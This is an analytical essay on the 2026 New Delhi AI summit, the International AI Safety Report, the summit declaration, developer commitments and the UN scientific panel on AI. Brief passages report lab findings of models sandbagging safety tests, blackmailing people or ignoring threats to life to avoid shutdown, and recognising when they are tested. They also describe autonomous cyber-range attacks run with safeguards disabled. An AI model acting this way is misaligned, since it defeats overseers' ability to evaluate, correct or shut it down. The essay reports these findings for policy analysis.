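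Teo also said that Singapore would update its list of priorities for safety research, adding more on multi-agent systems. The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came out in July, following a meeting of scientists in May. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and is meant to complement the Report. A companion volume sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is "least privilege", giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and another is that people must be able to interrupt it.

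### Risks that compound

Tiedrich asked Nelson whether the Report was right to cover more than catastrophic risks. Nelson said this breadth was the reason she had stayed involved. In her view, the danger to democracy comes less from any single risk than from "the compounding of those risks together". She listed manipulation by chatbots that flatter their users, the loss of control over one's own decisions, and anxiety about jobs. She considered a wrong diagnosis from a faulty medical system in some ways as important as a biological threat.

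Nelson did not explain in detail how the risks compound, but deepfakes and manipulative chatbots could, for example, make job losses harder to deal with by weakening trust in government. A government that wants to help people who lose their jobs needs voters to agree on roughly what is happening and to trust its response. Bengio agreed and added that, because so many people will use the same systems, such systemic risks could also become catastrophic, though more slowly.

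The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Report covers jobs and human autonomy in separate sections, and Nelson herself said the compounding becomes visible when one takes the chapters together. Even the separate effects are uncertain, as the Report's writers acknowledged in Washington. Nelson also praised the Report for keeping a broad view of risk, although the second edition had dropped bias, privacy and environmental impact. If risks matter most in combination, leaving out several of them is a bigger loss than it first appears.

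Her approach also needs different evidence from Bengio's. Laboratory tests can show which skills a model has, but not what happens to a society after five years of heavy use. Finding that out takes long studies of real people, which Tiedrich pointed out researchers cannot do quickly.

### Who should test the models

Beaumont wanted to see "a wide kind of ecosystem of third-party evaluators" grow over the following year. The institute tests leading models before and after release, but Beaumont said there were not enough safety and security researchers to do all the work in one place. Companies and governments already use Inspect, free software the institute published to help others test AI models.

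Beaumont first advised evaluators to be clear about what they want to measure, since some tests are misleading. Results also depend on how much computing a model may use while it works on a problem. A model that fails with little computing may succeed with more, so a test that sets a low limit can make a system look safer than it is.

The panel then discussed Tiedrich's question of whether governments or certified auditors, like those who check company accounts, should do the testing. Beaumont answered "all of the above" and suggested small pilots, such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision. Nelson also thought it was too early to choose, but she worried that everyone would invent a different test and wanted researchers to agree on a few standard methods.

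Nelson pointed to the Human Genome Project as a funding model. In 1990 and 1991, the project set aside about 3% of its research budget to study the ethical, legal and social risks of genetics, often before anyone had put the science to use. She acknowledged that this could not stop a scientist from illegally editing human genes, but when one did, researchers around the world had already discussed why it was wrong and could respond.

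Teo was more interested in what to test first. Her counterparts in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, were hearing from constituents angry about AI-made images, and their other pressing concern was cybersecurity. She said that if experts talked mostly about distant dangers, these ministers would lose interest before any foundations for cooperation existed. Her warning is useful for the Report, which has much to offer on both subjects but also has many pages on risks that ministers may find theoretical.

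Nobody explained how outside testers would get access to the models. Laws require companies to show auditors their financial records. Without a similar law, testers need the developer's permission, and a developer that dislikes their results can refuse it next time.

### Fully autonomous cyberattacks

Beaumont named biological and cyber capabilities when asked which risks in the Report stood out, and was watching cyber most closely. Beaumont said AI could already help with many stages of an attack, but "we're not yet seeing that fully autonomous". The Report took the same position. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of full autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses.

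In the same month, Beaumont's institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The previous November, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute reported that it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder tests. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest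 cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range, which the institute called Zero Energy, had stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The models had to find their own route, and they built or repaired tools along the way. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. One part of OpenAI's definition describes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

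The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took. The result therefore doesn't mean an ordinary user of the public model could break into a real company.

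It doesn't show that Beaumont was wrong in February either, since Beaumont was describing what people had seen by then. But the missing ability appeared in a test less than nine months later. The condition about safeguards may also become less reassuring. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays that small, criminals may be able to run a similarly capable model without safeguards in 2027.

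### A step between evidence and decision

The Report describes the evidence and leaves the decisions to governments. Nelson thought it did this well, though she noted that its sections end with "some nods to policy". She also hoped that it would give politicians "stronger political spines", and she went further than the Report by saying that everybody knew what was needed, including some form of regulation.

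Bengio proposed a middle course in which scientists, economists and other social scientists would set out reasonable policy options and the likely consequences of each, "without saying you have to take this one". The options would include doing nothing. Policymakers would still have to choose between competing values and interests, but they would better understand what each choice involved.

He gave no example, but Teo had just asked whether watermarks, hidden marks that identify an image as AI-made, were the right answer to harmful images. A very short options paper on her question might look like this:

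| Option | What it could achieve | Likely cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No new burden on companies | Victims have no new protection |
| Require removal after a report | Less spread on large platforms | The image is already public, and someone has to report it |
| Require watermarks | People can identify more AI-made images | Some tools will not add them, and a labelled image can still humiliate someone |
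| Require developers to filter abusive images out of training data | New models become worse at making such images | Older models stay in circulation |

A minister would probably find this more useful than another account of how common deepfakes are. Scientists could also add evidence for each row, such as how quickly platforms in Singapore remove images. The paper would not recommend anything.

It would still be less neutral than the Report, because whoever chooses the options has a good deal of influence over the decision. These four leave out criminal penalties for users and a ban on "nudify" apps, and a minister who favours either would have good reason to complain. Choosing which consequences to include raises the same problem. A paper that covers costs to companies but not effects on freedom of expression would favour some policies over others, even if every statement in it were correct.

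Another difficulty is that few predictions about the effects of a new law could meet the standard of certainty Bengio had set earlier in the session. He had said that scientists should claim only "things that they're totally sure about", especially when policymakers will use the information. Economists disagree even about how AI is affecting employment now. The writers could give wide ranges, which would be honest but not very helpful, or accept a lower standard than the Report's.

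The proposal would also be harder for governments to support. China, Saudi Arabia and the EU can all accept a finding that deepfake incidents are rising, but they might be much less willing to accept that one of their own laws does not work. The United States left the Expert Advisory Panel even though the Report had no recommendations, and an options paper would give other governments more to object to.

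The idea is still workable. The IPCC, whose practice influenced the Report's rules, assesses ways to cut emissions without telling governments which to adopt. But governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which protects their interests and takes a lot of time. Bengio has the final say on the International AI Safety Report.

The safest arrangement would probably be a separate document by different writers, with a published rule for choosing the options and room for dissent. A dispute over policy would then do less damage to the Report's credibility on the evidence. Bengio may have had something like this in mind, since he described a step after the Report and called its original mandate "great". According to Digital Watch's summary, he suggested an addition to the Report itself and Nelson agreed, but the transcript supports neither claim. Nelson talked about evaluation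 methods.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, for which Bengio sat on the steering committee, comes close to the idea with a note that sorts research priorities by policy area. For open-weight models, for instance, the note explains what is at stake and lists the research that experts consider most urgent, such as testing what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. Governments can use the note to decide what research to fund, but it doesn't cover what would happen if they passed a particular law.

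Even so, the Consensus is not entirely neutral. Bengio and colleagues write that it is "not a policy document", but they also call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the best available practices. Many readers would call that a policy recommendation, and it suggests that scientists find it hard to discuss solutions for long without favouring some.

### Sovereignty and checking agreements

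An audience member asked how the growing interest in sovereignty was affecting AI safety. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) treats sovereignty as a main theme of the summit and reports that the United States was offering its partners American chips, cloud services and models as a way to build "sovereign" AI.

Bengio defined sovereignty as a country's ability to make its own decisions and to succeed economically and politically, and said it "doesn't mean building walls around your country". Most countries need partners for this, he said, and some of the partnerships should cover safety because the risks cross borders. Teo agreed, saying that a country that tried to keep all of its AI within its borders would fail, cut itself off from the most advanced applications, and fall further behind.

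Their answer is sensible for a country of Singapore's size, but partnership can also bring dependence. A government that runs its public services on American models may have little choice if the supplier changes the price or the terms. Neither speaker explained how a smaller country could tell whether a partnership protects or reduces its freedom to decide.

Bengio also said that the world would eventually need international agreements on AI and "technology for verification of these agreements". If several governments agreed to test every very large model before training a bigger one, for example, each would want proof that the others were not secretly skipping the tests. Inspectors could look for large data centres and count the chips inside, but from outside they could not tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model or serving customers. The technology would have to show which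 it was without exposing company or military secrets.

He admitted that "we are far from that". Without verification, a country that keeps an agreement has to trust its rivals to do the same, and Bengio's argument that an AI treaty is in every country's interest depends on verification being possible.

### Bengio and Tallinn at AI Safety Connect

AI Safety Connect held three events during the summit week. The largest was a full day of talks and workshops on 18 February. One of its founders, Cyrus Hodes, told the audience that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of these summits and that the group wanted to put it back.

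Bengio appeared there in conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. According to Asianet Newsable, Bengio said that AI would be able to do most of the cognitive tasks people can do "in a matter of years, not decades".

The Manila Times' *GenAI risks overtake safety systems* (2026) reports more of what Bengio said, though it mixes this event with the ministers' session two days later. He described laboratory evidence of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety test to avoid restrictions. In other experiments, models had been willing to blackmail people or ignore a threat to someone's life to avoid being shut down.

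Bengio thinks part of the solution is a different kind of AI, which he is developing at his non-profit, LawZero. It would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its designers want to prevent it from stating anything false with high confidence. Such a system could not book a flight or run a company, which helps explain why, as Bengio admitted, the big developers were not giving the approach priority.

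Accounts of this event do not mention any discussion of the Report. The Manila Times introduces Bengio as its chair, so a reader could take his views for its findings, but the two differ in places. The Report uses four scenarios for progress up to 2030, including a standstill, and Bengio's forecast favours the faster ones. He also warned that a few countries could use AI to dominate the rest, while the Report has no section on the concentration of power. The Report's authority comes partly from the people who can correct Bengio when he goes further than the evidence, and they had no such role in the conversation on stage.

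The second event, on the evening of 19 February, was for industry. Asianet Newsable's *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event* (2026) describes a meeting that AI Safety Connect and the consultancy DGA Group organised at the Imperial Hotel for technology companies, banks and government representatives.

### The ministers' session on coordination

The last of the three events took place on the afternoon of 20 February, a few hours after the panel on the Report. Teo appeared again, with Malaysian digital minister Gobind Singh Deo, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank, and Tallinn. Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, moderated. She mentioned the Report once, in a list of existing foundations for cooperation, and then asked Cormann what to build next. Nobody else mentions the Report or uses any of its findings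 in Digital Watch's transcript.

Cormann wanted a better system for reporting incidents. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already published reports on how they manage AI risks, under a voluntary code that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. As a next step, he wanted companies to share their failures and near misses. If one developer's agent deletes a customer's files, for example, other developers could look for the same fault before it harms anyone else. Over time the system could grow into an international centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories.

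Companies will hesitate to report anything that might lead to a lawsuit, so Cormann proposed that those reporting in good faith should face no legal or commercial penalty. That would probably bring in more reports, but it could also protect a careless company from claims by people it has harmed, unless the rules protect only the report and not the conduct it describes.

Gobind worried instead that standards and laws remain "strong on paper" if no agency can enforce them. Malaysia had used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN to set up a regional AI safety network, and Gobind wanted each member to build its own institutions first and then share what it learned. Donahoe asked for concrete steps over the next 12 to 18 months, but the answer contained no dates or budget.

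Kim spoke for countries with few specialists, which cannot easily predict new kinds of attack. Kim advised them to build safety into their systems from the start and to learn from large companies' "red teams", staff who attack their own company's products to find weaknesses. Kim thought governments and companies were spending too little on this.

Tallinn worried more about the race inside the leading companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than about how people use AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports building it. More than 130,000 people had signed the call. Donahoe asked how a ban could work in practice. Tallinn replied that a $10 billion project is very hard to carry out, and impossible if illegal, so the huge sums going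 into AI make it easier to govern.

Tallinn has a point, because a company that needs billions from lenders and a very large data centre cannot easily work in secret. But a ban works only where a government enforces it, and Tallinn conceded that the United States depends on AI for its economic power and is reluctant to interfere. A worldwide ban would also need the kind of verification that Bengio had said that morning was far away.

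Cormann also said that it was sometimes right to slow down or pause, but he was asking for much less than Tallinn. He meant taking time to test and audit systems so that people can trust them enough to use them, whereas Tallinn wanted companies to stop building a particular kind of system altogether.

At the end, Donahoe asked for priorities for the next year or two. Many safety researchers feared that AI might be too advanced to evaluate after that. Tallinn again asked for a slowdown, and for the public to learn what the heads of AI companies know. Cormann said no single measure would be enough. Teo wanted the updated research priorities, which Singapore delivered in July, and better testing tools within 12 months, because without them even a careful company has no practical way to show that its model is safe.

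## The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report

The Indian government released the New Delhi Declaration on Saturday 21 February 2026, the day after Bengio presented the Report at the summit. It is a voluntary statement of about 900 words. The full text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not name the Report or contain the words "safety" or "risk".

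### Seven themes

The declaration follows the summit's seven working themes. Under each one, the signatories make general remarks and then "take note of" or "recognize" one or two voluntary initiatives.

| Theme | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on spreading access to AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
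| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |
| Science | A network of AI research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook |

In diplomatic texts, "taking note" of something means acknowledging that it exists without necessarily approving of it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

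The organisers had called the third theme "Safe and Trusted AI", but in the declaration it became "Secure and Trusted AI". Security usually means protection against attackers, while safety also covers accidents. It is a security failure if a criminal takes over a company's AI agent, but a safety failure if the agent deletes the company's files because it misunderstood an instruction. Apart from the word "robust", the declaration has little about accidental failures of this kind.

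The passage presents secure AI as a basis for trust and economic benefits. The signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also write that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". That statement would have been the natural place to mention a scientific review of the subject.

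The declaration does not mention misinformation, surveillance or new pathogens, but readers of the news could have thought it did. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an agency report, described the declaration as cautious about safety risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens.

Negotiators had settled the wording before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, differs from the final text only in minor grammar and spelling corrections. Three days later, the Council sent delegations the same text for the European Commission to endorse, with blanks for the number and names of the signatories. Nothing Bengio or the ministers said in New Delhi seems to have changed the wording.

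The Report had been out for a week by 10 February, and members of its Expert Advisory Panel had seen drafts earlier, so their governments had some chance to ask for a reference to it. The label "revised" means there was an earlier draft, but no copy seems to be public, so it is unclear whether someone removed a mention of the Report or nobody proposed one.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The most practical item in the security passage is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests, tools and good practice. A health ministry checking a medical chatbot in a local language could look there for a test before paying for a new one.

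Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group behind the Commons, described its progress in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast from the research institute Carnegie India. India will host the collection, and the OECD has agreed to direct its own users to it. But the Commons did not get enough money for development work, so it will start by gathering what others have made. In June, four months after the summit, Ravindran was still saying that it would be announced soon.

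His group also wrote the guidance note, which lists issues that a national AI policy should address but does not tell governments what to decide. It covers regulation as well as support for AI, such as computing power and training. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, about a quarter as many as endorsed the declaration. Ravindran said almost none of them would have endorsed a prescriptive note. The Report avoids recommendations for much the same reason.

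Ravindran, who chaired the summit's working group on safety, knew the project well, as he was also India's member of the Report's advisory panel in July 2025. When asked on the podcast what everybody should read, he recommended the International AI Safety Report, "particularly the previous version", and said he disagreed with many things in the current one, but did not specify them.

### Seoul named the review

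The Paris summit's statement probably did not mention the report either, but the Seoul summit's did. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative noted the interim report in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and looked forward to the final version. India and the United States, then under Joe Biden, were both parties to the statement.

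Ten countries and the EU said in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) that they intended to draw on shared scientific assessments to help "guide and align" their policies. They named the International AI Safety Report as an example. The New Delhi text does not give any scientific assessment such a role in policy.

The Seoul ministers were also far more specific about the dangers of AI. They named models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and models that could evade human oversight. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

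Transformer's *Leaked* has a draft of the Paris summit statement dated 30 January 2025, the day after the first edition of the report came out. The drafters praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not mention the report. The final statement was probably similar, since the draft uses "safe" or "safety" six times and Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, count six references to safety in the final version.

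| Summit | References to AI safety in the declaration, as counted by Singh and colleagues | Did governments name the review? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | It did not exist yet |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | Yes, in two accompanying statements |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | Not in the leaked draft |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | No |

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the New Delhi Declaration also leaves out the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which the Paris statement had mentioned. A government that disliked the Report might have objected to naming it, but the negotiators could equally have decided to mention only the summit's own initiatives.

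### Who endorsed it

The published numbers of endorsers differ mainly because countries kept joining. TIME reported before the release that the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had expected at least 70. India then delayed the text by a day to collect more endorsers.

| Count | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release, 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| The embassy's list | 87 | 2 | 89 |
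| Announced on 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 |

Vaishnaw gave the first count, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit:88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as the three countries that joined after the release. The embassy's list includes only Bangladesh of these three, so it most likely dates from after Bangladesh joined but before the other two did.

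The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) still gave the number of signatories as 91 in the second half of March. Singh and colleagues give higher, inconsistent figures. In one essay they count more than 92 countries and organisations combined, and in another they count 92 countries plus the two organisations. They do not name any additional signatory, so 91 is the safer number.

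The Report's advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, and all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list. Neither was among the three later additions, and there is no sign that either has signed since. Both had joined the ministerial statement in Seoul, and neither seems to have explained its absence from the list.

Nearly all the governments that backed the Report also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention it. The omission probably had little to do with their opinion of the science. About 60 of the countries that endorsed the declaration had no nominee on the panel, including the United States, which had just refused to back the Report. Mentioning the Report would have required these governments to acknowledge a project in which they had no official part, and India wanted as many signatures as possible.

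Britain's signature is harder to explain. Singh and colleagues recall that the British government declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it did not go far enough on national security. The New Delhi Declaration goes no further on that subject, and it does not mention the report, which Britain commissioned.

### What the companies promised

Thirteen AI developers made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The developers included Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Singh and colleagues. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. Ravindran said two companies declined to sign, but did not name them.

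There are two commitments, both voluntary. The Fortune article *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) calls them "safety commitments", which is right only in a broad sense of "safety".

Under the first, companies publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This addresses a gap in the Report, which found that economists disagree about AI and employment. But usage data can answer only part of the question. For example, if a developer reports that bookkeeping requests from Kenya have doubled in a year, Kenyan bookkeepers could be working faster, or their clients could have stopped hiring them. Economists would also need employment records to tell which.

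The New Delhi commitment also does not cover misuse, on which the Report had found the data poor. Developers can keep the commitment without publishing anything about misuse.

In the second commitment, companies agree to strengthen their testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the commitment as the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English may do worse in a language with little training data, and only a test in that language would show it. This fits the Report's warning that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. The commitment does not help with the Report's more serious testing problem, that models can recognise when they are being tested, because a model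 that can do this in English may well be able to do it in other languages.

Neither commitment builds on the safety promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul. Ravindran said the organisers had kept the guarantees "lightweight", and he defended the first commitment by arguing that governments cannot make policy on what nobody has measured. He is right, but the companies will do the measuring themselves.

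Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the voluntary agreements were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all, according to an agency report in Free Malaysia Today. He wanted governments to build binding laws on them.

### An American signature

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A day later the United States was on the list of countries endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, although it had refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit.

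The two positions are compatible because the declaration creates no governance, and the word "governance" does not appear in it. Under the declaration, cooperation is to respect "national sovereignty" and the charter on access to AI is to respect "national laws". No new body can tell a government or a company what to do. The leaked Paris draft, by contrast, had listed coordination in "international governance" among its priorities.

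The declaration's support for wider access to AI also helps the American AI exports that Kratsios was promoting. He told delegates that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country, and that countries could gain "strategic autonomy" by adopting the best technology, preferably American. According to Brookings, the United States was also promoting new ways to finance its AI exports, and a "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps to help countries use the technology. On the day of the speech, the United States and India signed a bilateral statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

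Brookings suggests that the United States' signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It is only weak evidence of that, since the country gave up nothing by signing. Kratsios called regulatory frameworks a necessity, but he meant national ones.

The EU also signed the declaration but read it quite differently, which shows how little the text settles. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the EU's endorsement as part of a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

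### Was safety sidelined?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, thought the American signature showed what the declaration really was: "another round of generic voluntary promises" with an "AI-industry approved" agenda. In January, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) had already written in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time".

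Kak's point about Washington is fair but limited, because China, Russia and the EU also signed, and they do not share an American view of regulation. Wide support shows that a text commits its signatories to little, but it is weaker evidence that companies shaped the text.

Other critics objected to different omissions. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's complaint that the summit did nothing concrete about predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them. A reference to the Report would have partly answered Brakel's complaint, but it would have done much less to answer Amnesty's, because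 the second edition no longer covered bias and privacy.

Brookings researchers who attended the summit called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and thought the spread of AI had replaced safety as its main theme. But they also heard a good deal about safety, mostly as a practical problem of testing and standards, and cited Bengio's presentation of the Report as one example.

Ravindran rejects the claim that India moved away from safety. According to Carnegie India's notes for the podcast, more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions focused on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". In the transcript, he hedges the figure ("more than 60 percent, I would say") and applies it to a wider category of access, safety, cross-border collaboration and "related matters". The notes leave out access, which was one of the summit's main themes.

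That one word could account for much of the figure. Suppose that, of ten sessions, two are about testing or dangerous abilities, five are about cheaper access to AI, and three are about neither. Ravindran's category would include 70% of them, and a narrow definition of safety only 20%. He did not describe a count, and nobody seems to have published one. Two people could produce a usable figure by separately sorting the official programme under a written definition and comparing their results. For now, the 60% is Ravindran's own estimate, given while defending his working group. The podcast's host also had a stake in the summit, since Carnegie India advised another working group.

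Ravindran's better argument was that in countries where AI could soon improve basic health care and schooling, opening with a remote chance of extinction would be "not the right way to frame it". He would rather encourage people to use AI and work out the protections as they do. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister on Bengio's panel, had said something similar about her colleagues in Southeast Asia. But deepfakes and cyberattacks are not remote risks or limited to rich countries, and the declaration omits them too.

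He also argued that trust is broader than safety, because AI should be safe and people should see that it is. This is true, but trust without safety is worse than having neither. A government can raise public trust with a campaign, but finding out whether people should trust a model takes testing that the Commons still lacks the money to develop.

Much of the disagreement arises because Ravindran and Brookings were describing what people talked about during the week, while Kak was describing what governments signed. Brakel looked at both and found plenty about safety in the discussions but little in what governments signed. Judging by the text, the critics are right about the declaration. Ravindran is probably right that safety was a common subject in the meeting rooms, but probably wrong that it filled 60% of them.

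The Report supplied the topics for the panel on 20 February, but none of its findings appear in the declaration. Even the ideas that Vaishnaw had praised in the Report's foreword, such as dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, are missing from the text his government put forward less than three weeks later.

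## The United Nations panel and the report's standing after the summit

The New Delhi Declaration also left out the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which has since become the Report's closest counterpart. The panel has 40 members and two co-chairs: Bengio, who also had a leading part in the Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the Report and days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva.

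### Forty experts and six weeks of writing

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 for three-year terms. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, according to the panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They come from 37 countries, by Mila's count. These include Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Ethiopia, none of which has had a nominee on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The Indian member is Balaraman Ravindran, who led the New Delhi summit's working group on safety.

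The members first met in March. Ressa told reporters at the launch that they wrote the text "in about a month and a half", according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The text shows signs of haste. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while a later chapter puts the figure at roughly 60% of American employment, compared with 1940. The panel also reports that monthly security bug fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. It calls this a 1,000% surge, but the increase is at least 1,300%.

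A more problematic passage, on health, credits an unnamed AI assistant with 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for an unnamed foreign rival. The cited source is a trade-press article about an assistant built on GigaChat, a Russian model. A health ministry would want to know this before relying on the comparison.

None of this affects the main findings, and the Report has small errors too. The speed also made the UN text more current. The Report uses evidence from before December 2025, while the panel's figures run to May 2026, so the panel could describe Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Report gave a figure of at least 700 million weekly users for leading AI systems, and the panel gives one of over a billion users for conversational AI.

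### How the two assessments differ

| | The Report | The UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Statement by the chair of the Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Who chooses the authors | Bengio, as chair | The General Assembly |
| Who settles disputes | Bengio | The members, by broad consensus |
| Subject | Capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
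| Main audience | Policymakers | Governments of all UN member states, then the public |
| Forum | The AI summits | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute, with Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

The UN panel covers most of what the Report had dropped, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, and devotes a section to the concentration of power. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13.

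The panel also goes further on language. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Because of errors like this, a hospital there could do more harm with a translation tool than without one.

The panel also gives much more space to benefits, and it is fairly careful about them. In one trial it cites, with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, students using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than students without AI. Those using a tutoring system that gave hints and led them through the steps did 127% better. But in a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, which suggests they had let it solve the problems for them. The tutoring system reduced this effect.

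This breadth leaves the UN document less room for detail. It has 58 pages including references, while the Report has about 150 before its references. The Report spends seven pages on biological and chemical risks. The UN panel mentions them briefly, mainly in a list of gaps in the evidence, partly because its mandate excludes military matters. An official who wants to know how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon still needs the Report.

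The two groups also handle disagreement differently. Ressa called the UN panel's preliminary report "the minimum we all agree on", but under its disclaimer no member has to endorse every point. It has no notes of dissent, so readers cannot tell which points divided the members. The International AI Safety Report's rules at least let an adviser put an objection in a footnote.

### In what sense it was the first

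The United Nations (2026) press release calls the document "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". It also quotes Bengio, who had already chaired two full assessments and an interim one.

The words "independent" and "scientific" in the UN text also describe the Report, because Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. Britain promoted the first edition in 2025 as the first comprehensive synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

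The other words are better supported. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio described the earlier project as drawing on experts from 30 nations, the EU and the UN. That made the project international, but 30 nations are less than a sixth of the UN's 193 members. The project was also mainly about risk. Its October 2025 press release on PR Newswire acknowledged the benefits of AI but described the focus as identifying risks and evaluating ways to reduce them.

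The claim is therefore true in the narrow sense that this was the first assessment of both the benefits and the dangers of AI by a scientific body that the whole UN membership had set up. But most readers would take it to mean that no international group of independent scientists had assessed AI before, which is false.

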